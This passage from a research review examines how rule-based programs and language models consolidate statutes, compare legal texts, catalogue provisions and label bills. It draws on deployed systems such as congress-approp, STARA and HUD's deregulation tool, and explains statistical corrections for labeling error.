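The bill posed the same problem as the Japanese table of contents. One passage replaced a tax rate of 0.125% with 0.094%, and then a rate of 0.094% with 0.063%. A system that applied both changes to the same number would cut the tax by half instead of a quarter, and the output would still look normal.

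### Programs that follow rules

Researchers were consolidating statutes with ordinary programs long before they tried language models. Amending instructions suit this approach because drafters reuse stock phrases. After removing quoted text and numbers, Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023) found in *Executing United States Bills into Law* that 130 words covered 97.3% of 284,094 amending phrases from US bills.

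They used this vocabulary to build a system for the US House of Representatives, whose committees must report how a bill would change existing law. The system translates each instruction into a formal command. For example, an instruction to strike "or" at the end of subparagraph (C) becomes a command that specifies the word to delete and its location. A separate program then runs the command on a stored copy of the law.

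Silber's French system, Legistix, works in a similar way. It turns an amending law into a short program that creates a new version of the article for each date a change takes effect. The program does not interpret the law, which Silber considers an advantage because consolidation is not supposed to involve interpretation.

The results vary enormously. The figures for the Japanese and Greek systems come from the review of earlier work by Prior and colleagues.

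| System | Format of the amendments | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogawa and colleagues, Japan (2008) | Structured XML | Accuracy | 99.47% |
| Silber, France (2023) | Structured XML | Operations automated | 93% |
| Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, US House (2023) | Structured XML | Amendments carried out | 69.2% |
| Garofalakis and colleagues, Greece (2016) | PDF | Accuracy | 37.1%, or 59.4% after manual corrections |
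| Prior and colleagues, Germany (2025), GPT-4.1-mini | PDF | Exact matches | 50.3% |

XML labels each part of a document, so a program can find where a paragraph begins and which words belong to it. A PDF mainly records where the letters go on the page. The three systems that read XML did better than the two that read PDFs, and the Japanese system needed only sixteen search patterns. Prior and colleagues conclude that format explains much of the gap between Japan and Greece.

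That is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it, because Greek drafters vary their wording more than Japanese drafters do and the systems don't all count the same thing. Silber's 93% is the share of operations that the tool could take over from human editors, and the paper doesn't explain how closely the results had to match. The House figure is the share of 194,151 amendments that the system could carry out, and the results were not checked against an official text. Running one system on the same amendments in both formats would settle the question, but none of the researchers did this.

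The House system also failed on some amendments even though the bills were well formatted. It parsed 94.5% of the amendments in the XML bills of the 117th Congress (2021–2022). But in 12.3% of cases it could not find the law to be amended, mostly because the database was incomplete. In another 11.3% the law did not contain the expected words, because either the data was faulty or the drafter had made a mistake.

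The system reports these failures, which is an important advantage over a language model. If a bill strikes the word "President" and the word occurs twice in the provision, the system issues a warning or an error unless the bill says "each place it appears". A language model will usually produce a complete, fluent section whether or not it found the right words. For an office with staff to handle the exceptions, a system that completes 69% of amendments and flags the rest may be more useful than one that completes all of them but gets a quarter wrong without showing which.

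The two approaches could be combined by having a model translate unusual instructions into formal commands and an ordinary program carry them out. The model then could not alter words that the amendment does not change, and a command that referred to missing words would fail visibly. Silber's paper mentions plans for a hybrid of search patterns and machine learning, but none of these studies tested one.

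### Comparing the texts first

When both the old and the new text exist, an ordinary comparison program can find the changes, and the model only has to describe them.

Most such programs look for the cheapest series of edits that turns one text into the other. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, explain the standard method, known as Levenshtein distance. Let D(i, j) be the cost of turning the first i words of the old text into the first j words of the new one. It is the smallest of three numbers:

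- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a word
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts a word
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 0 if the two words match or 2 if one has to replace the other

The program fills in a table of these costs and then works backwards through it to list the edits. For the invented section 8 of the Data Brokers Act, it would report on every run that "may" replaced "must" and "50,000" replaced "10,000", at a total cost of 4.

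If a drafter moves a 100-word paragraph, the standard method counts 100 deletions and 100 insertions, even though the law may be the same as before. Hermansson and Cross wrote a program, DocuToads, that counts a moved passage of at least five words as a single edit.

Researchers identified amendments by hand in 20 European Union laws. Across 60 pairs of documents, edit counts from the program DocuToads explained 84% of the variation in the number of these amendments, and the standard method explained 73%. For individual articles, the figures were 76% and 70%. DocuToads is therefore a good substitute for counting amendments by hand.

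It is less clear whether the counts measure how much the law changed. Hermansson and Cross argue that they do, because every word of a law matters and legislators seldom make changes without a reason. The Thai court cases in the previous section suggest otherwise, since many large rewordings did not affect the outcome and some tiny edits reversed it. The program also finds the shortest set of edits that turns one text into the other, which may not be the edits the drafter made.

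### Databases that remember each version

A comparison of two texts is reliable only if both texts are accurate. In *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025), Hudson de Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, proposes storing statutes as a graph, a database of linked records. Each article has a permanent record that links to every version of its text and to the act that produced each version. De Martim's follow-up paper, *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), specifies how a language model should use the graph.

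In one example, the question is what changed in Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution when it gained a right to housing. The model interprets the question and chooses the article from a list of candidates. The database returns every version of the article in date order, and the system finds the first one that contains "moradia" (housing). A link from that version leads to Constitutional Amendment No. 26 of 2000. An ordinary comparison with the previous version shows that the amendment inserted "a moradia" between the words for work and leisure and changed nothing else. The model writes the answer after this comparison.

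The model can still pick the wrong article or describe the change badly. But the system logs every step, so a reviewer can see which versions it compared and check the description against them. The links also let someone look up every provision that an amendment changed. A text search may miss some of these because the amended provisions often don't mention the amending act.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that when each version of a statute is stored as a separate complete document, a search returns many copies of identical text, because most provisions stay the same from one version to the next. De Martim's design stores an unchanged provision once and lets several versions share it.

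De Martim presents a specification and worked examples but does not measure how often the system gets the right answer. Its accuracy would depend on how complete the database is, and *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) warns that records of amendments are seldom complete. If a replacement is missing from the record, the old text appears to be current, and the comparison would run on the wrong pair of texts without an error message.

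### Changes that a comparison does not reveal

For a pending bill, the amended text of the law usually doesn't exist yet. Someone has to consolidate the bill with the current law before comparing the two versions, so errors in consolidation carry over into the comparison. The House system consolidates first and then compares.

Comparison software may fail even when it has both complete texts. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2021), a progress report on the House system, found that commercial comparison products were accurate on simple bills but often failed when a bill's structure changed. Matching shared wording can also fail when researchers use it to trace which proposed amendments made it into a final law. *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, a study of amendments in Spain, notes that this method doesn't work for an amendment like "delete article 12", because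 the amendment doesn't contain the words it removes.

The most important gap is that a comparison of the old and new text doesn't show how a bill affects provisions whose wording stays the same. Suppose a bill changes the definition of "data broker" in section 2 of the Data Brokers Act to include makers of mobile apps. A comparison would show the new words in section 2 and no change in section 8, even though the Commissioner's inspections under section 8 would now extend to app makers with enough records. Other acts might borrow the same definition, and their text would not change either.

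When an amendment changes a definition, a word search can list every provision that uses the defined term, and a graph of links between acts can add other acts that refer to the amended one, provided someone has recorded those links. Deciding which of those provisions now work differently requires reading them with the new definition in mind. A language model might help with that, but an exact-match score can't measure how well, because no official text states which provisions work differently.

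## Reports from systems already used on laws

Most of the tests described so far used texts that researchers had selected and often shortened. A working system has to handle whatever legislation it is given at full length, including 1,500-page bills, and its users need the results for their jobs. Records of such systems can therefore reveal problems that a test leaves out.

These reports are weaker as measurements. Few organizations have staff do the same work without the model for comparison, and few read a whole collection to count the errors, so the known errors are mostly the ones somebody happened to notice. LLaMandement and the MIT and CSET pilot processed large numbers of real documents, but people evaluated the models on only a few.

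### Checking every dollar in 32 spending bills

An open project called congress-approp turns US appropriations bills, which give agencies money to spend, into a searchable database. Anthropic's Claude (version not stated) reads each bill and creates a record for every provision, with an account name, a category, any dollar amount and a short quotation. Ordinary code then searches the bill for the amount and the quotation. The code also adds up the totals instead of using Claude's.

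The database covers 32 bills for the fiscal years 2019 to 2026 and has 34,568 records. According to *Accuracy Metrics*, an undated part of the project's documentation, the code found 18,583 of Claude's 18,584 dollar amounts in the bills. It also found 96.3% of the quotations exactly as Claude gave them and repaired the rest without a model. The check covered every dollar amount, so it is strong evidence that Claude rarely made up figures.

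The share of correct records may be lower than 99.99%, because a wrong record can pass the check. About 44% of the amounts appear in more than one place in their bill. In the main spending act for 2024, "$5,000,000" appears 50 times, so an invented grant of $5 million would pass. A real amount attached to the wrong account would also pass. The quotation makes such errors less likely, but it covers only about the first 150 characters of a provision and may leave out a later exception.

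The check can also miss swapped figures. The Continuing Appropriations Act, 2024, a stopgap law, changed 13 amounts by substituting a new figure for an old one, and the code found all 26 figures. It would still have found them if Claude had swapped the old and new ones, which would have made the largest cut, $620 million from migration and refugee assistance, look like an increase.

The project has no check on the categories. *LLM Reliability and Guardrails*, another part of the documentation, notes that it has no reference coding to score them against. A provision that begins "none of the funds shall be used for" could count as a "limitation" or a "rider", and the quotation would be accurate either way. When Claude processes the same bill again, the distribution of categories can shift by about 5%. The documentation calls such differences "cosmetic" if the totals still match. They may be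 cosmetic for someone adding up spending, but they matter to a researcher counting restrictions on it.

Some of Claude's labels affect the totals, because the code leaves out amounts that Claude has marked as a breakdown of a larger account. A wrong label can make the code count money twice or not at all. For eight bills, an automatic test checks whether the totals still match stored figures, but it doesn't check whether the stored figures were right. Comparing the totals with figures from the Congressional Budget Office, as the documentation recommends, is a better check because those figures don't depend on Claude's labels.

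The project's reporting contains an error that these checks were not designed to find. Its table for all 32 bills gives total budget authority as $21.5 trillion and net budget authority as about $840 billion. The net figure is exactly the sum for only three of them.

Omissions are harder to count. The records for the main 2024 act account for about 1,634 of its 1,734 dollar figures. Many of the other 100, such as loan ceilings and old amounts that the act replaced, didn't belong in the database, but Claude may have missed some provisions. The project measures completeness by these dollar figures, so it would not detect a missing provision that has no dollar amount, such as a duty to report to Congress. Records without a dollar amount make up 879 of the 2,364 for that act.

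A model also helped match provisions to the government's account codes. It made 2,914 of the matches. A spot check of 20 found no errors, which is still consistent with an error rate as high as 14%.

### Searching the whole US Code

Lawyers use the term "statutory survey" for a list of every provision on a subject. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) at Stanford University to produce such lists, and describe it in *What Is the Law?* (2025). STARA splits a legal code into pieces of about 1,000 words and adds to each piece the headings above it, the definitions of its terms and the start of any sentence carried over from an earlier piece. A broad keyword search then picks out several thousand candidates, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B classifies each one as belonging on the list or not.

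The researchers compared the results with three lists that people had compiled.

| Survey | Items on the existing list | New items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections that require reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Recall here means the share of the existing list that STARA found, so it leaves out anything that both STARA and the list missed. For crimes, both could miss an offence in unusual wording, because the people who made the list searched for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned" and STARA also begins with keywords. Surani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

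The researchers estimated precision by checking 50 results per survey by hand. For crimes, 49 of the 50 were correct, so the true precision could plausibly be from 89% to almost 100%. Only about a quarter of the crimes STARA found were new, so the sample probably included about 13 new ones. In the survey of reports, nearly four-fifths of the results were new, and the sample contained only two errors in total. The evidence that the old list of reports missed thousands of sections is therefore better than the evidence for 514 missing crimes.

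The Clerk of the House of Representatives publishes the list of required reports, which covers only about a fifth of the sections that STARA identified. If the researchers had treated this list as complete, STARA's precision would have been about 21% instead of 96%. The researchers also read the provisions on the human-compiled lists that STARA appeared to miss, and removed repealed provisions, typing errors and items outside the survey's definition before calculating recall.

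An earlier version of the paper reported 2,305 federal crimes because the researchers had not removed all the duplicates. The corrected number is 1,983. The mistake made the count 16% too high but did not affect precision or recall.

STARA was much better at finding crimes than at describing them. The researchers checked 50 of its descriptions, which covered what each law prohibited, whether the offence was a misdemeanor or a felony, and what the penalty was. They found that 76% were complete and correct, compared with 28% without the added context and more detailed instructions. The biggest improvement, from 32% to 70%, came from restoring the beginnings and endings of sentences that the law splits across several numbered parts. A wrong penalty is a serious error, so someone should read the statute before relying on these descriptions.

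General research tools did far worse at listing the crimes. In their best of three runs, Google's Gemini Deep Research found 14% of the crimes on the existing list and OpenAI's Deep Research found 4%. A legal product, Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys, found 7% and invented 121 provisions. These were early versions, and a newer agent might search much more thoroughly.

### San Francisco's commissions and reports

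San Francisco had no complete list of its commissions, so its City Attorney's Office worked with the Stanford team to make one. In a small comparison with people, two city employees each spent about two hours searching part of the municipal code. One found 21 of the 35 bodies already known to be there, and the other found 30. They found between one and eight of 24 possible new ones.

STARA searched the whole code and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes, for $0.86 in computing costs. Surani and colleagues estimate that the same search by hand would cost about $3,000. But the $0.86 doesn't cover the time people need to check the results and merge duplicates, which STARA doesn't do by itself.

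The city also used STARA to find legally required reports that were no longer needed. According to Apolitical's *How San Francisco used AI to clean up its municipal code*, the work began when one department asked for help with its own reporting rules, and the City Attorney's Office extended it to the whole city government. STARA identified 174 obsolete reports for deletion, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco uses AI to streamline municipal codes* (2025).

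The text of a law may not show that a report it requires is obsolete. Surani and colleagues give the example of a federal statute that requires the Federal Reserve to report every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. The government stopped making the coins for circulation in 2012, but the Federal Reserve still files the report and keeps recommending that Congress end the requirement. A model could find the requirement in the statute, but it would need other information to identify it as obsolete.

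In the federal survey, STARA also identified 1,119 reports that a 2022 law requires agencies to make public, and the researchers found only 42 of them on the official website. They checked 50 of STARA's decisions about which reports the law covered and found no errors. Even if 6% of all such decisions were wrong, about the most this check allows, most of the reports would still be missing from the site.

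### A tool for repealing regulations

In 2025 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried out a tool that recommended which of its regulations to repeal. Agencies make regulations under powers that statutes give them. The tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, obtained internal documents about the tool through records requests.

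HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) includes slides and a guide for reviewers. The tool compared each section of a regulation with the underlying statutes and marked whether any statute required it. Sections that no statute required became candidates for deletion. Deciding whether a statute requires a section is a demanding legal question, and "required" is a strict standard, since a statute may allow a rule without requiring it.

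One HUD employee told the Washington Post that in a couple of places the tool had labelled a regulation's wording as outside the statute when the wording was correct. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* quotes the employee as saying that "the AI read the language wrong". A HUD spokesperson declined to say how many regulations were under review, but said the tool was meant to add to staff expertise, not replace it.

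This shows that the tool made mistakes, but not how often. The employee mentioned only a few, and it isn't clear how many sections they had reviewed. Some errors may not have come from misreading. The tool received the statutes that each regulation cited as its authority, so if a citation was incomplete, the tool might not have seen the statute that required the rule.

Other recommendations depended more on policy than on law. One of the tool's nine criteria was whether a regulation's costs appeared to outweigh its public benefits. A reviewer could reject such a recommendation even if the tool had interpreted the regulation correctly.

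Press accounts differ on what happened to the regulations. The Daily Beast reported that the tool had already been used to "strip away" 1,083 of them. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool had helped make decisions on 1,083 sections, which could include decisions to keep a rule. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, HUD staff were to make the final choices, and a person familiar with the documents said it was unclear whether HUD had repealed any rule because of the tool.

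The review process made wrong deletions harder to correct than wrong decisions to keep a section. The guide told staff to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case". A reviewer had to write about three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section the tool had marked for deletion, but only one to delete a section it had marked to keep. A busy reviewer with doubts might therefore let a deletion stand. The completed spreadsheets record where staff disagreed with the tool, so they would be useful evidence of how it performed, but they would probably undercount the wrong deletions.

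### Complaints from the House's bill drafters

In August 2026, *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Politico report that AI-generated bills full of errors were swamping the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* adds that congressional staff and outside groups were producing drafts with tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. The office's lawyers reportedly spent longer correcting these drafts than they would have spent writing the bills from scratch. The OECD account is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and a language model wrote it from press coverage, so its details need some caution.

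Drafting is a different task from summarizing or tagging. A drafter has to turn a policy idea into rules, choose definitions and find every existing law that needs to change. A model could do this badly and still summarize a finished bill accurately. The tasks overlap most in amendments, because an instruction to replace words that the statute doesn't contain will fail however clear its purpose is, and human drafters make this mistake too.

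The evidence appears to come from interviews, not from a count of errors. The lawyers can probably recognize a faulty draft, but they may not know when a model helped write a good one. Staff and lobbyists also sent in flawed drafts before they had chatbots. The office could find out whether AI has made the drafts worse by recording which ones involved a model and how long each took to fix.

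## How errors in the data change policy findings

Researchers who use machine-made labels usually want a total or a comparison, such as the share of bills on a subject or the difference between two states. The accuracy of individual labels is a poor guide to the accuracy of these figures. A model can label 95% of bills correctly and still nearly double the apparent share of bills with a tag, while a less accurate model can get the share exactly right if it wrongly tags as many bills as it misses.

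### How 5% becomes 9.25%

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 bills should have the tag "government inspection". A model finds 90% of them and wrongly tags 5% of the other 950, so it tags 45 bills correctly and about 48 wrongly. A researcher who counts the tags will report that about 9% of the bills concern inspections, although the true share is 5%. Yet the model's accuracy is almost 95%, because it made only about 53 errors in 1,000 decisions.

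The distortion arises because bills without the tag outnumber bills with it by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces as many tags as there are real cases. Let θ be the true share, r the recall, f the false-positive rate (the share of bills without the tag that the model tags anyway) and p the share that the model tags:

p = θ × r + (1 − θ) × f

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies this equation to language models that grade other models' answers, but it holds for any yes-or-no label. With the recall and false-positive rate above, it gives these results:

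| True share | Share the model tags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 9.25% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 56% |

Misses and false alarms cancel out only when a third of the bills deserve the tag. The model overstates the share of bills with a tag if the true share is below a third, and understates it if the true share is higher. It also understates changes in that share. If the true share of inspection bills halved from 10% to 5%, the model's figure would fall by less than a third.

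### Recovering the true share

A researcher who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

p − f = θ × (r − f)

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, the true share. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to the raw scores from LLM judges. The formula corrects the total but can't identify which of the 92 tags are wrong.

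Researchers have to estimate the error rates from a sample of bills that people have labelled, and for a rare tag the corrected share is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If experts check 100 bills that don't deserve the tag and find that the model tagged 5 of them, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be 3% or 8%. The corrected share would be 7.2% if the rate is 3% and 1.5% if it is 8%. If the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the share of bills the model tagged, the formula gives a negative number.

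*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, then corrected the results for the model's errors. On 164 test pairs, the model recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers applied the correction to a collection of 65,704 pairs, setting the corrected share to zero for any group in which the model matched less than 3.2% of pairs. Because the false-positive rate was based on only three mistakes, they recalculated each result 10,000 times with slightly different error rates to reflect the uncertainty. They acknowledged that the correction assumes the same error rates throughout the collection. This assumption is often false for legislation.

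### Two states and a false gap

Suppose that 20% of the bills in each of two states contain a certain provision. The model never tags a bill that lacks the provision, but its recall is 70% in State A and 90% in State B. The measured rates will then be 14% for State A and 18% for State B. With 2,000 bills from each state, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 samples, so it would be highly significant in a standard test. Adding more bills would make the false finding look more certain. If the true rate in State A were 22% instead, the measured rates would be 15.4% for State A and 18% for State B, reversing the true ranking.

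Long omnibus bills could cause a model to miss more provisions in one state than in another. The relevant provision may be a few lines among hundreds of pages, or the software may cut off a bill that exceeds the model's length limit. In the BLT test, GPT-4o's accuracy in quoting amended provisions fell sharply as prompts got longer. If a model's recall is 90% on ordinary bills and 50% on omnibus bills, its recall is 70% for a state that puts half of these provisions in omnibus bills. A researcher comparing the two states might then mistake a difference in how their legislatures package laws for a difference in policy.

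Long bills also give a model more opportunities for false positives, which would raise a state's count. MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns that its model-made labels for AGORA's documents overstate coverage when a text contains governance-related language. Omnibus bills could therefore make a state's count too high or too low, so researchers need to measure recall and false positives separately for long and short bills.

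Using an average error rate doesn't remove the false gap between the states. Dividing both results by the average recall of 80% gives 17.5% and 22.5%, which widens the gap from 4 points to 5. Dividing each result by the state's own recall gives the right answer, 20% in both. Fiedler studied the same mistake in comparisons of AI models. Because the correction divides by r − f, it magnifies any difference that the shared rates fail to capture, especially when the labels are poor. In one test on biology questions, a correction with shared rates ranked the less accurate of two models higher, with high confidence.

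Recall may also differ between years. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) gave GPT-4o the first half of each description in a sample of 10,000 congressional bills from 1973 to 2016. It completed 344 of the descriptions word for word, so it had almost certainly seen those in training. If a model labels familiar bills better than new ones, a subject could appear to fade from the agenda when only the model's recall has declined.

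### What unequal error does to a regression

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with other characteristics, such as whether bills on a subject are more likely to come from one party. Suppose the outcome is the model's tag, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, and define the error as the model's label minus the correct one. Ludwig and colleagues show that in a linear regression

estimated effect = true effect + slope of the errors

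where the slope comes from running the same regression on the errors. In the two-state example, the errors average −6 points in State A and −2 in State B. Their slope is therefore 4 points, and a regression will report a 4-point effect of being in State B when the true effect is zero.

Even equal error rates can bias a regression by shrinking real differences, because more cases are missed where a provision is more common. The shrinkage can be severe when the tag is the explanatory variable instead of the outcome. In the opening example, 49% of the tagged bills and 0.6% of the untagged ones are actually inspection bills. Suppose inspection bills pass 20 percentage points more often than others, and the tagging errors are unrelated to passage. Tagged bills would then appear to pass only about 10 points more often than untagged ones (20 × (0.486 − 0.006) = 9.6).

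In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) used a simulation to show that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. They created 10,000 simulated patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. Three simulated annotators then labelled the records.

| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in 15% of records | 85.0% | 0.62 |
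| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Of the three annotators, the least accurate one produced the estimate of the drug's safety that was closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one's errors made the drug look much safer than it was and the other's made it look more dangerous. An estimate of a party's influence would be distorted in the same way if a model overlooked provisions mainly in that party's bills.

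### From an outdated text to a wrong count

A dataset on legislation may depend on several processing steps, and one mistake can pass through all of them. For example, the invented Data Brokers Act discussed earlier could make the Commissioner's inspections of data brokers optional instead of compulsory from 1 July 2027. In August, a research group might then count the jurisdictions with compulsory inspections.

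1. The group downloads section 8 from a website that has not yet applied the amendment, so the text still says "must".
2. A model summarizes the text as "The Commissioner must inspect large data brokers every year."
3. A second model reads the summary and assigns the tag "compulsory inspection".
4. A program adds one to the count.

Only the first step, downloading the text, went wrong. The tag matches the summary and the summary matches the downloaded text, so a reviewer can find the error only by checking the tag against the law now in force.

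Some errors do not affect the findings. The outdated text would not matter if the tag were simply "government inspection". Errors can also cancel out in the total. Outdated texts omit newly created duties and still include abolished ones, so if the two errors are equally common, the count will be right even though the list of jurisdictions is wrong. Errors are less likely to cancel out during a wave of new laws. If eight jurisdictions create the duty, two abolish it and the outdated texts miss half of each change, the count will rise by three instead of six.

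Other errors compound, as they do in chains of amendments. If a summary keeps 90% of the relevant provisions and the second model recognizes 90% of those, overall recall is 81%. The second model might occasionally guess a missing provision from context, but it can't do so reliably.

Compounding errors also widen false gaps between states, because a long bill is likely to lower recall at both steps. If recall at each step is 70% in State A and 90% in State B, overall recall is 49% and 81%. A provision that appears in 20% of each state's bills would then be found in 9.8% of State A's and 16.2% of State B's. The gap is 6.4 points, compared with 4 when recall differed at only one step.

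### How often the model changes the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labeling errors lead to wrong conclusions. The researchers collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as identifying the ideology of British party manifestos or the stance of tweets, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, first with the human labels and then with each set of model labels.

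A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference | 32% | 59% |
| Reverses a difference | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

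The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, missed far fewer real differences than the tiny Llama model but reported as many false ones. On one task, some labels led to wrong conclusions half the time despite a high weighted F1 of 0.93.

A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. Readers therefore have reason to distrust a study that reports one prompt without explaining how the researchers chose it.

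The 31% is not the chance that a given finding about legislation is wrong. Conclusions changed most often when the result was close to the threshold for significance, and a second team of human coders would probably have reversed some of those conclusions too. The models are also old, and the researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Newer models should do better, but GPT-4o and a much smaller model produced false findings at the same rate, which suggests that greater accuracy may not remove every kind of error.

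Two other studies also found that results depend on the choice of model. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Ludwig and colleagues used four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, to label the subjects of 10,000 congressional bills. They then estimated how each subject related to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's ideology, and whether the bill began in the Senate. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the prompt.

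Yang and Wang had eight models relabel Russian television news to test whether it mentioned officials more in good economic news than in bad. The original study, which used crowdworkers, found that it did. Labels from two of the models supported the opposite conclusion. Yang and Wang recommend repeating an analysis with several strong models. Different conclusions across models are a clear warning, but the models could also agree on a wrong conclusion if they share a bias.

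### Correcting a share with expert labels

A random sample of expert labels makes it possible to measure the errors and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. To estimate the share of bills with a tag, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Have the model label a large number of bills, N.
2. Draw a separate random sample of n bills from the same population, and have both the model and experts label them.
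3. Calculate the average error in the sample, counting each false alarm as +1, each miss as −1 and each correct label as 0.
4. Subtract the average error from the share that the model tagged in the large set.

As a formula:

estimate = average model label in N − average of (model label − expert label) in n

Suppose the model from the opening example tags 925 of 10,000 bills, or 9.25%. Experts label another 500 and find that the model wrongly tagged 24 and missed 3. The average error is (24 − 3) / 500, or 4.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9.25% − 4.2% = 5.05%. The method needs no separate estimates of recall and false positives.

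The 95% confidence interval, a range designed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

In the example, the combined estimate is 5.05%, plus or minus 2.1 points. The experts' labels alone give 25 cases in 500, or 5%, plus or minus 1.9 points. Adding the 10,000 machine labels makes the estimate slightly less precise because this model makes about as many errors as there are real cases.

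A more accurate model would make the machine labels worth using. If the model made only 2 false alarms and 3 misses in the sample, the margin of error would be about 1 point. Without the model, experts would have to label nearly 2,000 bills to get the same precision.

A refinement called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, adjusts how much the model counts:

estimate = expert share in n + λ × (model's share in N − model's share in n)

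Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Researchers choose the value that makes the interval narrowest. For the weak model above, that value is about 0.45, which reduces the margin to 1.5 points. Even a weak model can save some expert work if researchers don't give it too much weight.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently tested the original method and found that its confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should, while those from uncorrected predictions did not.

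### Correcting a regression

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for regressions in which the tag is the outcome. It gives every bill a corrected value to use in place of the tag:

1. Choose the bills that experts will label at random, and record each bill's probability of selection, π. This probability can vary between bills, but it must never be zero.
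2. Divide all the bills into groups. For each group, use the expert labels from the other groups to train a small statistical model. It predicts the expert's answer, g, from the language model's tag and other facts, such as the bill's length and state.
3. Calculate the corrected value for each bill.
4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

The formula for step 3 is

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

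where Y is the expert label, and R is 1 if experts labelled the bill and 0 if they didn't.

Suppose experts label 500 of 10,000 bills, so π is 0.05. About 48% of the language model's tags are correct, so g is 0.48 for a tagged bill. If experts didn't label the bill, its corrected value stays at 0.48. If they confirmed the tag, the value is 0.48 + 0.52 / 0.05 = 10.88. If they rejected it, the value is 0.48 − 0.48 / 0.05 = −9.12.

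These values are meaningless for a single bill, but each bill that experts labelled also represents 19 that they didn't, and the values average out to the right answer. If the model misses more provisions in State A, the expert labels from State A will raise that state's average. The correction works even if the predictions in step 2 are poor, but better predictions make the result more precise.

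Egami and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 congressional bills from the collection that the Comparative Agendas Project uses. They estimated how a bill's chance of being about macroeconomics varied with its sponsor's chamber, party and ideology, using labels from GPT-3, a 2020 model. When a tenth of the bills were about macroeconomics, GPT-3 was 90% accurate, the same as a program that always answered "no". Regressions on its raw labels were biased, and their confidence intervals missed the true values too often. The corrected regressions had neither problem. When half of the bills were about macroeconomics, the typical error of the corrected estimates was 14% smaller than with expert labels alone, and 31% smaller when GPT-3 received five examples. By a rough calculation, achieving that 31% reduction with expert labels alone would take about twice as many of them.

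### What the corrections require

Neither method corrects the experts' mistakes. The experts also need to label the law now in force, rather than the summary or downloaded text that the model saw, so that the sample measures the combined error of every step from the source text to the tag.

The expert-labeled sample must be drawn at random from the same collection as the rest of the bills. Researchers can't substitute labels from last year's bills or from bills chosen because they looked difficult. They can sample omnibus bills at a higher rate than other bills, as long as they record the selection probabilities and use a formula that accounts for them. Bills without the tag also need a chance of selection, because they include any bills the model missed.

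Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the model's labels don't depend on the expert sample. If researchers rewrite a prompt until it matches the expert labels, the errors in that sample will look smaller than those in the rest of the data. Researchers should use one set of expert labels to choose the prompt and another for the correction.

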